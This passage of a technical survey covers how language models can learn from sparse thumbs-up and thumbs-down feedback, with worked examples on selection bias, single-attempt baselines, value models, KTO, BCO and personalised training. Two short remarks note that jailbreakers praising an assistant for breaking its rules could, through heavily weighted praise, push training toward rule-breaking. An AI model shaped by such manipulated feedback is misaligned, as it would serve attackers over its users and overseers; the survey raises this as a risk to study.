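Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. They identified four barriers, and both the assistant and the user contribute to each one. The table's last column adds what a log would probably contain.

| Barrier | Assistant | User | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
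| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Starts a new chat or does the work alone | The conversation stops |
| Verifiability | Makes claims that are hard to check | Skims the answer and accepts it | No complaint about the error |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what the user means | Can't put the problem into words | A vague complaint |
| Informativeness | Does too much or too little | Types the request again | A retry with no reason given |

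Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback at all. Others gave up easily, for example after two basic mistakes.

In the second part of the study, 20 people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, an interface the researchers built to lower these barriers. It let users attach comments to particular passages, compare versions side by side and open a panel where the model asked questions about a vague complaint. The share of feedback that referred to the user's goal rose from 32% with ChatGPT to 58% with FeedbackGPT, and the share that said what to change rose from 66% to 91%. Feedback messages more than doubled in length. The share that was clearly worded rose only from 78% to 85%, which could be chance.

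So the interface partly determines how much a learner can get from each reaction. But participants rated the finished texts almost the same, and nine of the 20 felt that giving the right feedback was still their burden. All the participants were volunteers doing an assigned task for at least 20 minutes, and someone with a deadline may not bother with the extra tools.

### Reading silence from behaviour

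When the user says nothing, software can still record what they do. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses copying as an example. A user who copies an answer probably likes it. But if a user doesn't copy it, the record is the same whether they rejected the answer, liked it without needing a copy, or disliked it in a conversation where nobody would copy anything. Logs can also miss dissatisfaction that comes later. *Who's in Charge?* notes that people who regret acting on an assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

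In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the preferences of users who give no feedback. They paid 59 online workers to question chatbots about topics of their choice, and recorded their mouse positions and, through webcams, where they were looking, about ten times a second. In 695 cases, the workers saw two responses side by side and chose the better one. Models given only the text predicted this choice 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used reading behaviour reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it.

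Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. Mouse data is also easier to collect because a website can record it without a camera, although doing so without consent would invade users' privacy. Much of its value seems to come from scrolling, so it is less informative for short answers.

The 64% is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using the whole dataset, including the cases on which they later tested the model. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%. The one-feedback setting also doesn't offer a side-by-side choice. In a version with one response at a time, the model predicted whether a worker preferred the current response to the previous one. It was right 63% of the time, against 52% from text alone, but on only 248 examples. The results may also not carry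 over to people using responses in their own work, since these readers were paid to choose between answers. A programmer may spend a long time on a response because they like it or because they are looking for a bug.

### What the gaps do to the statistics

The feedback that does arrive is not a random sample. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, treat it as data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been. Suppose a share $q$ of responses is satisfactory, satisfied users click thumbs up at a rate $r_+$, and dissatisfied users click thumbs down at a rate $r_-$. The approval rate among the ratings is then

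$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-},$$

which equals $q$ only if the two rates are the same (or if $q$ is 0 or 1).

Suppose a service receives 800 thumbs up and 1,200 thumbs down from 100,000 interactions, an approval rate of 40%. If satisfied and dissatisfied users both click 2% of the time, then 40% of the responses were satisfactory. But if satisfied users click 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 6%, the same counts mean that 80% were satisfactory. Collecting more clicks of this kind would not reveal which case is true.

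Morandi and Viswanathan simulated such ratings on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it required rough estimates of how often thumbs up arrive and how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond. Without these estimates, similar methods were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. The researchers expect operators to know both figures from their feedback channel, but as the example shows, operators can't work out the second from the counts. A developer could estimate it by asking a random sample of users for ratings.

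A learner can still improve when the average rating is wrong, as long as better responses get better ratings. They do when $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the same for every kind of response, but some faults are easier to notice than others. For example, one style of answer might be good 80% of the time and have obvious faults, so that 10% of users who get a bad answer complain. Another might be good only 60% of the time but have well-hidden faults, so that only 2% complain. If 1% of good answers of either style get a thumbs up, thumbs up make up 29% of the ratings for the first style and 43% for the second, so the learner would move towards the worse style.

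The shortage of praise also affects learning. If praise scores +1, complaints score −1 and there are 17 complaints for each piece of praise, the average is −0.89. A learner that uses this average as its baseline gives each complaint an advantage of −0.11 and each piece of praise +1.89. One piece of praise then counts as much as 17 complaints, so a few jailbreakers praising an assistant for breaking its rules could have a large effect. Including silent users with a score of 0 makes the weights more even, but the average becomes −0.16, so responses that got no feedback have an advantage of +0.16. The learner then reinforces these responses, including those that made people give up.

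Users differ in how readily they complain. Nam and colleagues mention that personality and stress influence what people write, but they don't measure either. Correcting for leniency would require several ratings from each person, but the Google logs contain only about 200 ratings for 372 developers. The alternative is to average over many people. When Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models. This may be partly because individual habits averaged out, but more users also bring a wider range of tasks.

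## Learning from a single score

GRPO learns nothing from a single attempt because the attempt's own reward is also its baseline. The policy gradient, the older method that GRPO builds on, works with one attempt per task. Without other attempts to compare against, its estimates are less precise, so it needs more tasks to learn the same thing. A better baseline reduces the number of tasks needed.

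### The gradient from one attempt

For one task $x$, the policy's expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Training changes the probabilities of the responses but not their rewards. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

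The last expression is an average over responses from the current policy, so one response and its reward are enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The estimate is correct on average, though usually wrong on any particular task.

Take the support assistant from the example on reusing old feedback. It gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and users approve of A in 50% of cases and of B in 90%. Suppose a single weight $z$ controls the choice, with B's probability equal to $\sigma(z)$. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.8 when the assistant gives B and −0.2 when it gives A, so the average update is

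$$0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \;-\; 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.064.$$

This is exactly the slope of the approval rate. It is positive, so B becomes more likely, although no user has seen both replies.

The average update equals the slope, 0.064, but each individual update is 0.8, −0.2 or 0, so the learner has to average about 124 ratings before the standard error falls to half the slope. Subtracting the average approval rate of 0.58 from every reward doesn't change the average update, because a constant baseline cancels out when averaged over the policy's responses. It does make the updates less noisy, which reduces the number of ratings needed to about 28.

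### How much a baseline saves

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the mean squared multiplier on the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

The first term comes from chance in the individual attempt, which no baseline removes, and the second comes from error in the baseline. At a 90% success rate, the total is $0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9$ with no baseline and 0.09 with the right one. If successful and failed responses have gradients of similar size, a learner without a baseline needs roughly ten times as many tasks for the same precision. At a 10% success rate, the totals are 0.10 and 0.09, so the baseline makes little difference.

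The baseline may depend on the task but not on the response. *Le Critique* (2026) gives a more general condition for unbiasedness, which allows the baseline to use extra information if that information is independent of the next token given the text so far. GRPO breaks this rule slightly by including each attempt's own reward in the group mean. With $K$ attempts, this multiplies every advantage by $(K-1)/K$, compared with a baseline made from the other attempts alone. For four attempts, the factor is 0.75, which is harmless.

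### The average over a batch

The replacement for the group average that takes the least compute is the average reward across a batch of different tasks. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Each reward is part of its own baseline, but in a batch of 1,024 this only scales its difference from the average of the other rewards by 1,023/1,024. The standard deviation also varies little between batches of that size, so dividing by it mostly changes the step size.

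Differences in difficulty stay in the advantages, as in this batch of four invented tasks:

| Task | Outcome | Expected success | Advantage with the expected success as baseline | Advantage with the batch mean as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Success at task 1 is almost certain, but the batch mean reinforces it as strongly as success at task 3, which was a toss-up. By the formula above, the extra noise equals the spread of the success rates around their average, which here adds about 0.06 to an unavoidable 0.185. If half the tasks always succeeded and half always failed, the right baseline would make every advantage zero, while the batch mean would add noise of +0.5 or −0.5 to each one.

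### A running estimate for each prompt

A learner that sees the same prompt repeatedly can keep a record of how often it succeeds. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO), store a count of successes $\alpha$ and a count of failures $\beta$ for each prompt, and use $\hat v = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ as the baseline. After an attempt with reward $r$, the counts become

$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r),$$

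where $\rho$ lies between 0.875 and 0.96 and makes old outcomes fade. It is lower when the policy has changed a lot since its last attempt at the prompt.

Suppose $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 2$, so the estimate is 0.75. A success has an advantage of $1 - 0.75 = +0.25$. With $\rho = 0.875$, the new counts are 6.25 and 1.75, and the next attempt at this prompt has a baseline of 0.78. SPO uses the estimate from before each attempt as the baseline, so the baseline does not depend on the response.

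Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter. In each batch, the model made eight attempts at each of 256 problems with GRPO, and one attempt at each of 2,048 problems with SPO. On five sets of competition problems, the most common of 32 answers was right 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. But a user of an assistant gets only one answer, and the average accuracy of single answers was practically equal, at 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO, up from 48.1% before training.

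That is still a good result for single attempts, since the two methods used the same number of scores. One reason is that GRPO got no training signal from many of its scores, because between 60% and more than 80% of its attempts were in groups where all eight attempts had the same outcome.

### A model that predicts the score

PPO's critic, also called a value model, predicts the final reward from the task and the response so far. It learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards. Unlike a record of past attempts, it can predict rewards for new tasks.

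In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO), Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) focus on making the value model accurate enough for one attempt per prompt. They train it on a large set of examples before the policy starts learning, then update it twice for each policy update. They also freeze its attention layers, which relate words to one another, because training them made it unstable.

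They tested SAO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, mostly on competition mathematics with Python. It scored 97.3% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school competition. Ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% before collapsing after about 160 steps. GRPO scored 93.5% when it also used SAO's rule of ignoring tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model wrote them. That rule therefore accounts for most of the gap between SAO and ordinary GRPO, and the remaining 3.8 points are a better measure of what the single-attempt design adds.

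The AIME score fell to 95.0% with one value-model update per batch instead of two, and to 90.6% with the value model's attention layers unfrozen. Replacing the value model with the average of the last eight rewards on the same prompt gave 79.8%, no better than the 80.4% the language model scored before reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't include SPO, which starts with a better estimate and adjusts how quickly it discounts old rewards, so this poor result may not hold for per-prompt estimates in general.

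The value model used for SAO isn't public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Li²SAO* without training the value model in advance, using a 4-billion-parameter model. When the policy started learning, the value model's predictions were considerably worse than always predicting the average. They became as good as the average after about 30 steps on plain mathematics and 36 steps on mathematics with Python. At 128 attempts per step, this took between 3,800 and 4,600 scores. If users rated 2% of interactions, an assistant would need around 200,000 interactions to collect that many.

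The single-attempt method started slowly. After 100 steps, it was 9.9 percentage points behind GRPO on plain mathematics and 6.0 points behind with Python. By step 500, it had nearly caught up on plain mathematics and was slightly ahead with Python. Bai and colleagues then used groups of eight attempts for about the first 140 steps, to train both the policy and the value model, and single attempts afterwards. This combination beat both methods, with final scores of 67.0% and 64.6%. A deployed assistant can't collect such groups from users, but a developer could prepare the value model this way in a simulator before release.

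A separate value model also takes up a lot of memory. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the language model itself to predict the reward. The predicted reward is the difference between the model's scores for two reserved vocabulary entries that it never writes. This reduced peak memory by 15% to 36% compared with PPO, and the time per training step by about 23%.

Liang and colleagues tested three model sizes on ALFWorld, a text-based household with tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Averaged over three runs, SAPO succeeded at 94.6%, 96.1% and 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks, from the smallest model to the largest. PPO, which like SAPO used one attempt per task, was within two points of it at every size, while GRPO reached 72.8%, 77.6% and 83.8%.

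The next table shows final success rates in percent. For mathematics, the rate is average single-answer accuracy. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs. In every row, both methods made the same number of attempts per batch, but GRPO made eight attempts at each prompt.

| Study and method | Model | Tasks | One attempt per prompt | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Ding, SPO | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets, with Python | 56.0 | 55.7 |
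| Hou and colleagues, SAO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2025, with Python | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| Hou and colleagues, SAO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-Bench Verified | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, SAO without advance training | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024–2026, no tools | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| Bai and colleagues, SAO without advance training | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024–2026, with Python | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| Liang and colleagues, SAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 96.1 | 77.6 |
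| Liang and colleagues, SAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 83.6 | 66.1 |

### When every task is new

In these experiments, "one attempt per prompt" means one attempt *per batch*, and the same prompts come back in later batches. Bai and colleagues made 64,000 attempts on about 17,000 problems, or nearly four per problem. Liang and colleagues made 19,200 attempts on ALFWorld's 3,827 tasks, or about five per task. Xu and Ding also made eight attempts at every prompt before training to get a first estimate of its difficulty. They favored prompts with success rates near 50%, whereas a deployed assistant has to take whatever tasks its users bring.

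If no task ever returns, SPO has no earlier scores to base its estimates on. The developer can start every new prompt from the same guess, such as the overall success rate, but this amounts to using the batch average again. Xu and Ding tested something very close to this by removing the per-prompt estimates and keeping only the normalisation across the batch, and accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped sharply. In another test, they kept the estimates but skipped the eight initial attempts. Training was unstable at first and ended at a lower level, even though the estimates could still improve as prompts came back.

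A developer could keep one record for each type of task, such as billing questions, which would remove some of the differences in difficulty. The developer could also estimate difficulty in advance. *ThinkPrior* (2026) does this for prompts that the model in training has not yet attempted, using responses generated beforehand, but it uses the estimates to choose training prompts rather than as baselines.

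Value models seem better suited to new tasks because they can generalise from the text. But these experiments don't show how well they generalise, since a value model can also memorise the success rates of prompts repeated four or five times. In the deployment-style test by Fallah and colleagues, where each scenario appeared once, PPO reached a final pass rate of 49.0% and REINFORCE++ 43.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

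### One score for a long response

A single score also doesn't show which part of the response deserved it, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a support agent finds the right order, refunds the wrong account and sends a polite confirmation. The customer reports a failure. If the expected success rate was 0.6, the advantage is −0.6, and the simplest update applies it to every token. This makes finding the right order less likely, along with refunding the wrong account. After a success, any unnecessary steps the agent took become more likely.

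The errors average out over many tasks. Attempts in which the agent finds the right order succeed more often than those in which it doesn't, so training reinforces that step more than it discourages it. But a long response contains many choices that share one score, so separating their effects takes many tasks.

A value model can speed this up by predicting the outcome again after each step. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before step $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward received at that step, the change in expectations is

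$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

PPO usually combines these changes through generalised advantage estimation,

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of what happened later counts towards step $t$. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) For the failed refund, the predictions might be as follows:

| Step | Predicted success before | Predicted success after | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
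|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right order | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Refunds the wrong account | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Sends a confirmation | 0.1 | 0 (actual outcome) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the agent gets credit for finding the order. But this credit depends entirely on the value model's predictions, and if the model wrongly predicted failure after the first step, training would discourage that step. With $\lambda = 1$, the first step gets the blame for everything that followed. Bai and colleagues prove that errors in a fixed value model then add noise but no bias on fresh attempts, whereas with a smaller $\lambda$ such errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. Liang and colleagues use 0.95 in both of their environments.

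For agents, some of the text between actions comes from tools, such as the contents of a web page. SAO leaves this text out of the calculation and compares the prediction at the end of one action with the prediction at the start of the next. Hou and colleagues also tried giving all the tokens in a turn the same advantage. After 400 steps, AIME accuracy was 85.8% or 87.3%, depending on how they calculated the turn's value, compared with 89.8% when each token had its own advantage. Liang and colleagues, however, use one advantage per turn, and it works well on ALFWorld, where each turn ends in a single short command.

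Finer credit assignment probably explains much of SAPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld, where an episode can last 50 turns. GraphGPO, a group-based method that estimates how far each step is from success, reached 92.7% with the smallest model and 95.3% with the middle one, both within two percentage points of SAPO. Bai and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since the value model eventually helped on problems with several tool calls but not on those with a single written solution.

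### From automatic checkers to human scores

In most of these experiments, a program checked the answer or the state of the environment, but human scores contain errors unrelated to the response. Suppose an assistant succeeds 90% of the time, but 20% of users, at random, click the wrong button. The approval rate is then $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$. Even with the right baseline, the mean squared multiplier rises from 0.09 to $0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.19$. The difference in average rating between a success and a failure also shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so reaching the same precision takes about $(0.19/0.6^2)/0.09 \approx 6$ times as many ratings.

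The gradient still points in the right direction on average, as long as the errors are equally common for all responses. A value model can learn that certain tasks get low ratings, which removes part of the effect of difficulty. It can't predict a user's leniency unless the text or the user's history reveals it.

Hu and colleagues came closer to human feedback with a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 varied prompts. REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult chat requests, and GRPO with four scored 46.8, so one response worked about as well as four when a reward model supplied the scores. But the reward model had learned from people who compared two responses, and it applies the same standard to every prompt, while thousands of users who each rate one response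 would have different standards. The paper's strongest results on tool use come from a different version of REINFORCE++ that samples several responses per prompt, so they don't apply here.

Hou and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change. Their model wrote texts in one of several styles, and a language-model judge gave a reward of 1 only if the text was good and in the currently favoured style. That style changed from cute to *chuunibyou* (the grandiose manner of a teenager with imaginary powers), then to classical. SAO recovered faster after each change and ended with higher rewards than a method whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards.

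Using an old average as the baseline can make the multiplier much larger. If the success rate suddenly falls from 80% to 10% and the baseline stays at 0.8, the mean squared multiplier is $0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58$, more than six times the 0.09 it would be with the right baseline. SAO's value model also has to learn the new preference, but it can adjust its predictions to the style of the text it is reading. However, the judge scored every text by the same rules, so the experiment tests adaptation to a change that affects all users at once, not disagreement between users.

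None of these studies trained on ratings from the people who had asked for the responses, and none had to deal with missing scores. If users complain more about obvious faults than about hidden ones, the feedback is biased, and a baseline that depends only on the task cannot correct that bias. Even if ratings were missing at random, collecting enough of them would be difficult. If users rated 2% of interactions, it would take 3.2 million interactions to collect the 64,000 scores that Bai and colleagues used in one training run.

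## Substitutes for the missing comparison

Most services receive single scores too slowly to train on them alone. One way to learn more from each reaction is to compare the response with a substitute for the second response that the user never rated. The substitute can be an average over everything the model might have written, a set of further attempts that a trained model scores in the user's place, or the user's edited version of the draft.

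Each substitute requires an assumption that comparing two ratings of the same task would not. An average has to be a fair standard for every task, a trained model has to be right about responses nobody rated, and an edit has to improve the text. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly with simulated users. The assumption about edits has held up best so far, though only against mild errors.

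### A reference point

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of responses, doesn't need a separate reward model. It uses an implied reward $r_\theta(x,y)$, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. This reward is a log-ratio, the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its old one, so that

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = e^{r_\theta(x,y)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

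Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same task, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\beta$ sets the scale. The rejected response serves as a baseline for the preferred one, and this baseline is missing when each task has only one response.

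Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took a replacement from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) gives each rated response the value

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs up,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs down,} \end{cases}$$

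and minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big].$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much praise and complaints count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, both weights are 1, the reference point is 1 and the log-ratio is 2, which means that the model now gives this response about 7.4 times the probability that the frozen copy does. If the user liked the response, its value is $\sigma(2-1) = 0.73$ and the loss is 0.27. If the user disliked it, the value is $\sigma(1-2) = 0.27$ and the loss is 0.73. Training reduces the loss by making a liked response more likely or a disliked one less likely.

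The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward of all the responses that the current model might give to the task:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big].$$

KTO replaces the one rejected answer in DPO with the average alternative. Computing this average properly would require sampling many new responses, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each task in a small batch with the response to a different task and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, using zero if the average is negative. The whole batch shares this reference point, although in theory each task has its own. For example, if three mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, all three tasks get the reference point 0.2.

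In KTO, a thumbs up always makes the response more likely and a thumbs down always makes it less likely. The reference point $z_0$ affects only the size of the change, whereas a good baseline in a policy gradient can turn a mediocre rating on a hard task into a positive advantage. If a strict user gives a thumbs down to a good answer to a hard tax question, KTO therefore still makes that answer less likely.

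Ethayarajh and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their experiments because their labels came from comparisons. They took datasets of response pairs and labelled the preferred response as liked and the other as disliked. Anything the two responses shared, such as the difficulty of the task, did not affect which one was preferred. In the strictest tests, they kept only one response per task. This cut one dataset by 72%, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on the remainder did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. On another dataset, KTO training with one response per task gave 50.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.5% for KTO with both responses and 40.0% for DPO.

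So the learner doesn't need the second response, but the labels still depended on it. These results therefore don't show that ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would work as well. The reference point also doesn't explain most of KTO's lead over DPO, since KTO still scored 49.5% on GSM8K without it.

KTO can also compensate for the shortage of praise. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that praise in total counts for between 1 and 1.5 times as much as complaints. Peng and colleagues found 17 complaints per piece of praise in WildChat, and at that ratio the weight on praise, $\lambda_D$, would be between 17 and 25.5 times the weight on complaints, $\lambda_U$. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the liked responses and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and the model still did better than one trained with DPO. However, such a large weight multiplies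 the influence of praise from jailbreakers too.

### Complaints and praise about different tasks

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, arrived at a similar loss by treating the implied reward as the output of a classifier that separates liked responses from disliked ones. The Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) loss is

$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{liked}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta r_\theta - \delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{disliked}}\big[w(x)\log\sigma(\delta - \beta r_\theta)\big],$$

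with a reference point $\delta$ and a weight $w(x)$ that depends on the task.

The connection to comparisons is easiest to see with $w = 1$. For a liked and a disliked response to the same task, let $a = \beta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \delta$ and $b = \delta - \beta r_\theta(x,y_l)$. Then

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss. The logarithm of $1 + e^{-(a+b)}$ is the DPO loss, because $\delta$ cancels in $a+b$. The BCO loss is therefore always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two implied rewards, so BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average implied rewards of liked and disliked responses. If $\beta = 1$ and these averages are 2 and 0, then $\delta = 1$, and a response with an implied reward of 2 has a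 0.73 probability of being liked.

That is the same 0.73 as in the KTO example, but the two losses change the model by different amounts. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards a liked response when $\beta$ and the weights equal 1.

| Implied reward minus reference point | Push under KTO | Push under BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
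| +1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When a user praises a response that training has made very unlikely, KTO barely updates the model, whereas BCO makes its strongest update. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as protection against wrong labels, although they concede that it may also ignore examples that are hard but important. The experiments don't settle which is better. Replacing KTO's value function with a logarithmic one, like BCO's, lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points. But Jung and colleagues found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on a set of assistant dialogues. On the same dialogues, the classifier loss with the midpoint outperformed DPO for one of the two models they tested.

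The weight $w(x)$ corrects for some kinds of task getting positive ratings more often than others. Suppose an assistant writes well but codes badly, and users rate 100 responses of each kind. Writing gets 80 thumbs up and 20 down, while coding gets 20 up and 80 down. BCO trains a small classifier to predict from the task alone the probability $p$ of a thumbs up, and weights each thumbs down by the odds, $p/(1-p)$. Each thumbs down then counts as 4 for writing and a quarter for coding, so the weighted totals are 80 and 20, equal to the number of thumbs up for each. Training therefore has to separate good coding answers from bad ones instead of suppressing coding answers in general. This roughly reproduces the cancellation that a shared task provides, but it only works for kinds of task that the classifier can recognise, and it doesn't correct for differences between strict and lenient users.

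Jung and colleagues tested what happens without these weights. They built training sets in which most liked responses came from one source of tasks and most disliked responses came from another. When only a quarter of the data came from tasks with both kinds of response, training with KTO or the unweighted version of BCO made the model worse at tasks from the source with most of the disliked responses. The full version of BCO still improved the model on those tasks.

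Another test is closer to a deployment because its labels did not come from choosing between two responses. It used one response per task and counted it as liked only if it had the top helpfulness score. KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three such datasets, while BCO improved it on all three. Adding both corrections, the midpoint and the weights, to the plain classifier loss modestly raised the model's win rate against GPT-3.5, from 12.2% to 16.2%.

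### One user against the others

With equal weights, KTO settles contradictory feedback in favour of the majority, so someone who always wants vegan recipes would lose out if most users don't. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate add-on to the model for each user. It treats the user's own past writing as liked and other people's writing as disliked, rather than using ratings.

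Other people's writing is much more plentiful than the user's own, which can distort the reference point. Suppose the user's texts have an average implied reward of 2 and other people's texts an average of 0. The midpoint is 1, but the average over a batch with nine texts by others for each of the user's is only 0.2. Ma and colleagues object that KTO and BCO estimate their reference points from such mixed batches. BCO's formula gives both groups equal weight, so for BCO the objection is to how the reference point is estimated. Their method, C-BPO, keeps a running average for each group and uses the midpoint of the two, which in this example stays at 1 whatever the mix.

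The other problem is that most of what other people write is perfectly good. Penalising all of it would also penalise clear sentences and correct facts. Let $L^-$ be the average loss from treating a set of texts as disliked, and let $s$ be the share of other people's writing that would suit this user too. C-BPO estimates the loss on the remaining texts as

$$\frac{L^-_{\text{others}} - s\,L^-_{\text{own}}}{1-s},$$

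and replaces a negative result with zero. With $s = 0.4$, a loss of 0.7 on other people's texts and 0.9 on the user's own, the estimate is $(0.7 - 0.36)/0.6 \approx 0.57$. The subtraction cancels most of the penalty on features that the user shares with everyone else.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks, measuring how many words the output shared with what the user had actually written. In all five tasks, KTO and BCO did worse than fine-tuning the model on the user's own texts. On product reviews, for example, KTO scored 0.298, BCO 0.315, plain fine-tuning 0.319 and C-BPO 0.353. Using misleading negative examples was thus worse than using none. The separate averages mattered most for users with little past writing. With 1.5 texts by others for each of the user's own, C-BPO did worse than plain fine-tuning if it estimated the reference point in the usual way.

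The experiments on changing the mix went only to 1.5 to 1, far from the imbalance in WildChat. The subtraction might also help with real complaints, since criticised responses are often mostly right, but confirming that would need a test with ratings.

### A model that scores in the user's place

A reward model can supply actual alternatives instead of an average. In the simplest version, it learns from unpaired feedback by minimising the squared error

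$$\sum_i \big(R_\phi(x_i,y_i) - R_i\big)^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the user's rating and $R_\phi$ the model's prediction. The policy can then make eight attempts at a task, the reward model scores them all, and GRPO compares the scores. No user has to see the attempts. Meta's model for predicting "Love" reactions and the one that Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat replies both learn from reactions to single responses.

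If the reward model scores all tax answers too low by the same amount, the error cancels when the group average is subtracted. The model does have to rank responses to the same task correctly, but a single rating gives no direct information about that ranking. A reward model could predict a 2 for every tax answer and a 5 for every birthday message and still fit the ratings quite well. All eight tax answers in a group would then get the same score, so every advantage would be zero. A developer who only checked how well the model predicted new ratings might not notice this problem.

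Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore measure agreement within each task. They correlate the scores of the reward model, which they call a proxy, with those of an expert over several responses to the same task, and then average over tasks. If training changes each response's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage $A_{\text{proxy}}$, a small step changes the expert's average score by about

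$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big].$$

This is positive as long as the two agree on balance about which responses are better than average for their task.

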